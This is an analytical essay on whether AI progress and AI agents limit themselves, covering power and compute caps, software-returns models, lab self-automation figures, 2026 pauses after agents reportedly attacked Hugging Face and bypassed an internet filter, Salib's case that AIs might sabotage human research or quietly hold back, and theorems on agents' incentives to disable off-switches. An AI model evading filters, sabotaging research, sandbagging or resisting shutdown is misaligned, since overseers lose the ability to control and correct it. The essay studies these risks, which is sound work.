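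A federal order went further in January 2026, as a winter storm approached. It allowed ERCOT to direct certain customers' backup generators to run, even beyond the limits in their pollution permits, until it expired on 27 January, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). ERCOT did not ask data centres to run theirs, Bisnow reported in *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*.

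The strictest rule so far came in July 2026, when the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre that shares a grid connection with a wind farm. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the site must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. Crusoe, one of the applicants, objected that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data, but the commission treated that as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in exchange for a quicker connection. The summary suggests that the rule could push developers toward large batteries and sites with no grid connection. The wider site already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction.

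In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the Texas grid, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its approvals. Developers who withheld information about ownership, finances or water could lose access to the grid, as Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The pause does not apply to approved sites already under construction or sites that generate their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

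All of these are trips, because someone has to declare an emergency or give an order. The trigger is a shortage of electricity, which is unrelated to how capable the AI in the building is or how long it has been running unsupervised, so these measures would stop a dangerous system only by coincidence.

### Proposals to cap computing

Several research proposals would limit the computing itself, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an international agreement that would set a threshold for either total FLOPs or FLOPs per second, with inspectors verifying all computing above it.

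Other proposals would put the limit inside the chip. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has described "offline licensing", in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and a "fixed set" design, which would stop chips from joining large clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends the licensing idea into a "pause button" for governments. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a quota of FLOPs. Once the chip had used its quota, it would slow sharply or shut down until the regulator renewed its licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), based on an idea of David Dalrymple's, proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could enforce limits on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes chips that run only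 jobs a verifier has approved in advance, and estimates that such chips are two to five years away.

Unlike the Texas rules, the chip schemes remain proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but the customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own chips.

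A quota on the computing used for one model is a ceiling. An expiring licence and advance approval of each job are trips, because somebody decides whether to renew the licence or approve the job.

### The case for physical limits

The argument for relying on limits on power and computing is that a program can copy itself or rewrite its own code, but it can't make the electricity it runs on. Every computation takes time and happens in a particular place, on equipment that somebody has to supply with power. A limit on supply would therefore apply to every system, including one that hides its intentions from its developers.

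Progress also appears to need enormous amounts of computing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. If the supply of computing stopped growing and its efficiency tripled every year, the next halving would take between 12 and 13 years.

But that error measures how well a model predicts, not how difficult a task it can complete. METR's time horizon rose about two hundredfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in less than three years. Useful ability can evidently rise quickly while prediction error falls slowly.

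### What a fixed power supply would allow

Suppose a government froze the electricity supply to AI at today's level. The work done with that electricity would still grow as models and chips became more efficient:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At the lowest of these rates, a 100-megawatt site could do as much computing three years from now as a 2,700-megawatt site can today. Even if the government cut the power supply by 90%, efficiency gains would make up the loss in about 25 months if efficiency tripled each year, or 15 months if it rose sixfold. A freeze would still slow growth, because it would remove the part that comes from building more data centres.

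How fast efficiency is improving is uncertain, and most of the evidence concerns prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, although much of the progress at the frontier had come from using more expensive models.

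Epoch AI gives reasons to expect slower progress. Models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Prices also fall for reasons that save no electricity, such as cheaper chips. Three times a year is therefore a more cautious assumption than six. But some energy savings are available immediately. Ma and colleagues found that fixing the H200's clock at a lower speed saved up to 32% of the energy used to generate text, while slowing generation by less than 1%.

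### More capability buys more power

The supply of chips and power is also growing, and its feedback with capability is positive, like the RBMK's void coefficient. A more capable system is worth more to customers, and its developer can spend the revenue on more chips and power, which help make the next system more capable.

By October 2025, large customers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 205 gigawatts, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 70% of the total, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025). The requests exceed what companies will build, since a developer can apply in several places for the same project. Texas law now requires applicants to disclose such duplicates.

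If agents use up the available computing, its price rises and some customers use less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how this could make long agent runs more expensive while everyday users switch to smaller models. A price that rises with use is a form of negative feedback, and it needs no regulator. But a high price also encourages companies to build more data centres, and customers willing to pay it would keep the most capable systems running.

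### The cost of a long run

Cost could also limit a single run if each additional hour of work cost more than the last. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated hourly costs from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He divided the cost of a task by the time it would take a person, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with the $120 METR used for a human software engineer.

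GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. The cost per task therefore rises from about $10 to $240, nearly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, where it would fail half the time.

A person's hourly rate stays about the same however long the task is. An agent's hourly rate is lowest at a task length Ord calls its sweet spot, and it climbs for longer tasks. The lowest rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, and models that could do longer tasks tended to have higher ones. Ord treats this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier agents is rising exponentially, but he warns that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models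 may be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI agent does them, so the agent's cost should be judged as a share of a person's. Using invented data as an illustration, the post suggests that each new model keeps that share low on longer tasks than the previous model could, and that most of the gains in 2025 were of this kind. Ord's hourly rate already accounts for task length, so the disagreement is about whether new models complete longer tasks at the same hourly rate or only at a higher one, and nobody in the exchange had the data to settle it.

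Epoch AI replied that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, GPT-5's $120 per hour would become $12 to $24 a year later, so cost would delay long runs but not prevent them.

Failed attempts add to the power and computing a task uses. If an operator retries until the agent succeeds, the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon needs 64 attempts on average at a task that takes a person 72 hours. Under his later formula, in which the failure rate falls during a task, it needs about 8. When the horizon doubles to 24 hours, these averages drop to 8 and about 4.

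The operator also has to know which attempt succeeded. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human checking, more than computing, is the main cost of complex tasks. That makes short, checked runs more economical and gives safety researchers more time. The post estimates that agents will not have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan until about January 2029. It expects the advantage of short runs to disappear if agents learn to stay coherent over long tasks as people do.

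### How these limits do on the four tests

For any one model, the cost of a long run acts as negative feedback, because going further costs more. This effect weakens with each new model that is cheaper or more reliable, so it fails the sign test for the same reason that accumulating errors do. The chip's throttle counteracts only heat, and the grid rules respond only to electricity shortages.

Throttling is fast enough to supply the feedback. But Texas allows a site 30 minutes to disconnect, which would give an agent time to do a great deal of work, including copying files elsewhere. Chip licences would take much longer to introduce, because new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use.

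An AI agent's dependence on electricity is a more independent limit than anything in its own behaviour, because retraining can't remove it. But people set the level of that limit, and they can build a gas turbine or decline to renew a rule. Cost also depends on people, since a high bill stops a run only if someone has set a budget and enforces it. If an agent used stolen computing, someone else would get the bill.

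Even a severe limit on computing could leave many AI agents running. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at the same time. If a limit made 99% of that memory unusable, the rest could still run at least 330,000 agents.

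## Does AI that builds better AI slow itself down?

Companies that build AI systems increasingly use those systems to help build the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But research usually gets harder as a field advances, and if it gets harder fast enough, progress slows with each generation of AI. An AI might also decline to build a successor it could not trust, or its developers might stop if test results alarm them.

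### Fermi's pile

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They compare AI development with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's companion website, tells that story. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium dioxide under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. Smaller piles had warmed up and settled. On 2 December Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing. The multiplication factor k reached 1.0006, and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times. Then Fermi shut the pile down.

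At a k of roughly 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction, and nobody could have responded in time. Fermi knew this from theory, but someone who knew only how the smaller piles had behaved would have had no reason to expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI has a threshold of this kind, and that nobody understands AI nearly well enough to say where it is.

They also answer the objection that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. A character in an imagined dialogue says, "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low," and points out that a bullet has a maximum speed and still pierces skin. The reply is sound because the objection relies on there being a limit, but it doesn't establish that the AI loop is above the threshold or ever will be. That would require an estimate of the AI equivalent of k.

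### Software returns

Economists have long modelled how progress makes further progress harder, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies one of their equations to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the software returns, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

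In the simplest case, software efficiency has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also count improvements in ability, by estimating how many extra copies would be as useful as the improvement.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort grows in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before, because improvements have become harder to find. But the AI researchers also get through that research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

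2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. For r = 1.2 that is 0.89, and progress speeds up. For r = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress slows down. At exactly 1, the doublings keep an even pace.

The table starts from a doubling time of three months, which is Davidson and Houlden's assumption about recent software progress, and gives the length of later doublings in months:

| Software returns | 1st | 2nd | 6th | 11th | 17th |
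|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r stays at 1.2 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| r stays at 0.7 | 3 | 4.0 | 13 | 59 | 348 |
| r starts at 1.2 and falls to 0 over 33 doublings | 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 11 |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than two and a half years. No real technology can do that, so r must eventually fall.

If r is constant and below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last. But this resembles a reactor with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction, which is safe only until someone adds more. A negative reactivity coefficient can also bring a reaction under control after it has started to run away. The AI equivalent is an r that falls as capability rises, which could slow a loop that began with r above 1.

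The last row of the table behaves like this. It follows the rule in Davidson and Houlden's model, where r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the best possible software. They guess that this limit is between a million and ten million billion times beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The row uses a limit about ten billion times beyond that AI.

The loop damps itself there, but late. The value of r passes below 1 only after software has become about 45 times as efficient, and progress then continues at a slowing pace. The first sixteen doublings, an improvement of some 65,000 times, take about four years. If automation also made research eight times as fast from the outset, which is Davidson and Houlden's median guess, they would take six months. (Davidson and Houlden add a factor for the waste that comes from many researchers working in parallel.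 It makes both the speeding up and the slowing down gentler and doesn't change which of them happens.)

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds an explicit counterpart to k. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines it as

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Below 1, its effect fades.

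In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75 because half of each gain is lost along the way. It rises slightly above 1 as these losses shrink, then falls back as research gets harder. Self-amplification can therefore be temporary, but the progress it produces remains, whereas a reactor's power drops again after a pulse. In the most extreme scenario, the time between AI that matches people and AI far beyond them shrinks from 72 years to under half a year, even though R drops quickly as the system nears its limit. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different cases, not as forecasts.

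Fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1. More money and more chips speed up a damped loop as well as an amplifying one, and a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration. In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to train and test a successor acts somewhat like delayed neutrons in a reactor. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an advantage can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research capacity a company adds. With a one-month cycle, it could double in under two months. This delay gives people time to act, but it does not reverse the growth.

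Laboratories also learn from one another, so damping inside each one may not be enough. Suppose three laboratories each have an internal R of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. The group's R is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

New ideas have become harder to find in most fields that economists have studied. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Steady progress in agriculture or semiconductors has needed more and more researchers.

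This history bears on only half of the question. Better tractors don't produce more agronomists, so in farming the product doesn't help offset the growing difficulty of research, whereas AI can do AI research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each step takes more work. If each doubling needs twice the work of the last but the workforce has tripled in the meantime, the next doubling still arrives sooner.

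Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research would overcome the difficulty. They found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. If so, r is above 1, and progress would accelerate after AI had taken over the research.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r by starting from Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 for image-recognition software and adjusting it. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements that developers make after the main training. They cut it to 3 because the supply of computing for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find new easy gains by moving to ever-larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for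 returns worsening by 2030. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would speed up, at least initially, at about 60%.

The answer depends heavily on individual steps in this chain. It would be about 0.6 without the first doubling and about 2.1 without the cut for fixed hardware. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that the formal presentation could make the results look firmer than they are. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the returns for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models and found ranges on both sides of 1, but the data on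 both research effort and results were poor.

### When experiments run short

The most plausible cause of a falling r is a shortage of computing for experiments. An AI researcher can think of a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires running them. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

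Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of running experiments, one after the other. AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the project from 20 days to 11, and AI that thinks a hundred times as fast cuts it to 10.1. Faster thinking alone can never make the project more than twice as fast. Each gain in capability therefore speeds up research less than the one before, and λ and r shrink towards zero, which would be real damping.

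Davidson and Houlden assume a much milder limit. In their model, thinking can always substitute for experiments to some extent, at a constant rate. By their formula, replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast would make software progress about 15 times as fast, whereas the example above caps the gain at a factor of two. Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about which of these is closer to the truth, and the data do not settle it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how laboratories had responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

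Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. This argument holds if small experiments are informative. If the important experiments have to be as large as the leading models, more efficient algorithms may not help much, since developers usually use the saved compute to train a larger model.

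*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper that Hans Gundlach co-wrote, found that recent algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year at large scale and 1.5 times at small scale. If better algorithms help only when run with more computing power, software progress on fixed chips would eventually stall. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were looking for them, and on a fixed stock of chips they would look for ones that work at smaller scale.

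### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses current numbers to estimate whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. Progress is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is above 1.

One of these is the return to research, which they estimate as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. Another is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They estimate this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The third is how much one extra point on the index adds to research productivity, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. For the product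 of the three to reach 1, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these numbers, the loop would sustain itself if switching staff from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To see whether that is likely, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Over the same period, Anthropic's engineers came to report that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56, well below 1. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate and is probably too high.

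They also say the effect is getting stronger, with each point on the index adding more to research now than it did when models could only complete a line of code. They expect an acceleration in the narrow skills that AI research needs before one in broader abilities, and the first might be only a temporary spurt. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of training, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost.

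The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of development is counted. Substituting that for the threefold estimate, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the requirement to about 7% per point, which the 9% would meet. But technical workers in a METR survey estimated the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling spread over the same 16 points is only 4% per point.

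Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's writers, discussed its limits in a July note from METR (2026). They reviewed reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic reports a steep rise in its use of AI to build AI. Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code by the spring of 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice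 64% of the time, while the models released in 2025 had done as well as the researchers.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5.6 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026).

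These mostly measure how much AI the laboratories use. They can rise steeply while r stays below 1, because lines of code and money spent are inputs to research. Calculating r requires knowing how much better the next system becomes for a given amount of work, and neither company publishes enough to work that out.

METR has tested AI's research output more directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%, mostly on ideas that failed. METR had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each, and their contributions were small. However, heavily optimised code is hard to improve, and a laboratory's newest training methods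 may still have easy gains left.

### An AI that distrusts its successor

Even if research stays easy enough for the loop to run, an AI might choose not to run it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, takes the standard argument that people should fear superhuman AI and applies it to the AI. His premises are that any level of capability can go with any goal, that capable systems will seek resources and protect themselves (instrumental convergence), and that it is hard to make a system pursue the goals its maker intends (alignment). If all of this is true, a system more capable than its maker endangers its maker, whether the maker is a person or a machine.

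Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to help. If it tells the new system to collect steel, the new system may take apart the hardware the old one runs on. If it gives the new system its own goal, and that goal credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, it has created a stronger competitor.

Giving both AIs the same goal function would not solve the problem either, because training often instils goals other than the one it rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a game where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, including those it had no use for. An AI trained to make paper clips might similarly come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same reward, might come to value casting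 it. The first AI can't copy its real goals into the second, because they are spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody knows how to read.

Salib then asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: noticing this danger, improving AI, and aligning an improved AI. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, so he expects AI to notice the danger first and solve alignment last. He predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", until somebody solves alignment. He thinks people would have a fair chance of solving it before the AI did. If several such AIs cooperated, they might also hold back human research by corrupting a team's data or planting bugs in its code. A developer would have good reason to regard this sabotage as a failure of control, even if it slowed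 progress.

One objection is that an AI could improve without changing its goals, by running more copies of itself or using faster chips. Salib answers that copies whose goals refer to themselves would compete with one another, that large groups drift away from what their members want, and that building better hardware is slow and easy for people to notice. The first answer depends on the AI caring which copy does the work. Also, much of the software progress that r measures consists of making an existing model run on less compute, which allows more copies of it without creating a successor whose goals might differ.

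Another objection is that the AI might solve alignment before it can improve itself. Salib agrees that it would then improve itself without pause. He thinks this is unlikely, and argues that if alignment turned out to be easier, people would probably solve it soon as well. But even if self-improvement comes first, as he expects, the AI's reluctance lasts only until it learns how to align its successor, and a laboratory that puts thousands of capable AI researchers on alignment shortens that period.

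The AI might also not mind being replaced. Salib concedes that a system might "accept replacement gladly" if its successor shared its highest priorities perfectly. The same holds for a system with no lasting priorities, since a model that works only to finish its current task loses nothing if the next model has different goals. Salib's argument covers agents that plan around their own goals. He explicitly excludes narrower tools that people use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger.

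Today's models work on their successors. In 2024 Salib observed that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear a better one, but was not yet very good at AI research. Models have since become much better at it, and the laboratories' figures show them doing more of it every few months. Being able to explain the danger has evidently not been enough to make models reluctant to do this work. This does not refute Salib's claim about agents with lasting goals, however, and a model that quietly held back would be hard to tell from a weaker one.

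### Developers who pause

Developers can also stop the loop themselves, and in 2026 two leading developers stopped parts of it. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

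A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story.

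Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses show that companies will slow down somewhat when something alarming happens. In reactor terms they are trips, because somebody has to notice the problem and decide to stop, and the same people decide when to start again. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. While one company pauses, its competitors also keep working and may pass on their advances.

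Developers can also change the threshold for a trip. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company had a reason, since a pause by a developer that is level with its rivals may change little about what gets built. But the change makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when every developer is under the most pressure to keep going.

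### The four tests

The growing difficulty of research provides negative feedback if r falls as capability rises. r must fall near the limits of what software can do, and a shortage of computing for experiments could lower it sooner. Current evidence suggests the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger, which is the wrong direction for a self-limiting system. The reluctance Salib describes would provide negative feedback only over a middle range of capability. It would appear when an AI understands the danger and disappear when the AI can align its successor, much as the RBMK's feedback changed sign with power.

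Research difficulty provides fast feedback because it rises immediately with each improvement. Pauses have come days or weeks after the events that prompted them. That may be fast enough while a new generation of models takes months to build, but too slow if AI shortens the cycle.

The difficulty of research is also a more independent limit than any other considered so far, because it needs no sensor or decision and no developer can train it out of a model. Companies can still ease a shortage of computing power by buying more chips, and a new method can open up more easy improvements. An AI's reluctance to build its successor is a much less secure limit, because a developer who encountered it would have strong commercial reasons to train a more willing model.

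The research loop's own damping looks weakest at limiting how far software improves in total. In the example with a falling r, software still improved by a factor of thousands within months if automation gave research a fast start. A more severe shortage of computing power could stop the process far earlier, perhaps after a single doubling of research speed. Nobody has yet run the experiments that would show which outcome is right.

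## Why would a more capable agent resist being stopped?

The best-known theory about advanced AI predicts that agents will resist being stopped more as they become more capable. It holds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on, and that a more capable agent has more to gain from staying on and more ways to do so. If an agent's motive to continue when people want it to stop instead weakened as it became more capable, that would also be a form of damping, and the strongest systems would be the easiest to switch off.

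### Staying on as a means

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Steve Omohundro used a method from economics in 2008 to argue that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, keep its goal from changing, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program in these tendencies. A system that is off makes no further progress toward its goal, so it has a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised this in 2019 as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

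The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means because those means help with so many final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion website, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel.

Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of capability can go with any goal. Salib starts from the same premise. If it is true, an agent does not become willing to stop merely by getting better at its work, and that willingness has to come from its training or design. The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so capability and acceptable goals could still go together in practice if the same training produces both.

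(Words such as "want" and "motive" describe how an agent chooses here. They don't imply that it feels anything.)

### What staying on is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of whatever it pursues on every future step, and nothing once it is off. It values a unit one step away at γ units today, a unit two steps away at γ², and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. Avoiding shutdown now is worth

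γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

A more capable agent might earn 3 units per step instead of 1, which triples the value of staying on:

| Discount factor γ | Earning 1 unit per step | Earning 3 units per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 297 |

If an agent loses 20 units of reward by disabling its off-switch, then with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and earnings of 1 unit per step, it will leave the switch alone, because its discounted future rewards total only 10 units. The same agent earning 3 units per step will disable the switch, because its total is 30. Greater capability may also reduce the reward lost by disabling the switch, so the motive can grow both because the agent earns more by continuing to run and because it loses less by disabling the switch.

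The gain from staying on depends on how long the agent would keep collecting reward. An agent whose task will be complete in five steps gains less than 5 units by staying on, however patient it is. An agent gains nothing if another system would take over and do equally well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes both points and adds that an agent that would do better by continuing may still be unable to prevent an interruption. An incentive in a theoretical model is also not evidence that a particular trained system has that motive.

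### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and several later theorems build on their version. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as roughly how much reward the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

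Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can occupy only one state, where the average reward is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in the better one averages 0.67. With nine states to choose from, it averages 0.9.

A very patient agent can now choose between switching off and going on to any of those nine states. If a reward function makes the off state the best of the ten, swapping its reward with that of any other state gives a reward function under which the agent does best by staying on. There are nine ways to make the swap, so for every reward function that favours shutdown there are nine that favour staying on. The proof relies mainly on this symmetry. Turner and colleagues show that it exists in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, and that most reward functions there make it optimal to keep options open.

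The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which no real system does in a complicated environment. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives someone could change. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the result still describes a tendency across possible goals and does not establish how any one agent will behave. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimise reward.

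Developers also don't pick reward functions at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to allow for this by considering only the goals that fit an agent's training, and assumed the agent was equally likely to have learned any of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it could shut down. Training had not determined the rewards there, so the swapping argument applied again and most of the goals favoured staying on.

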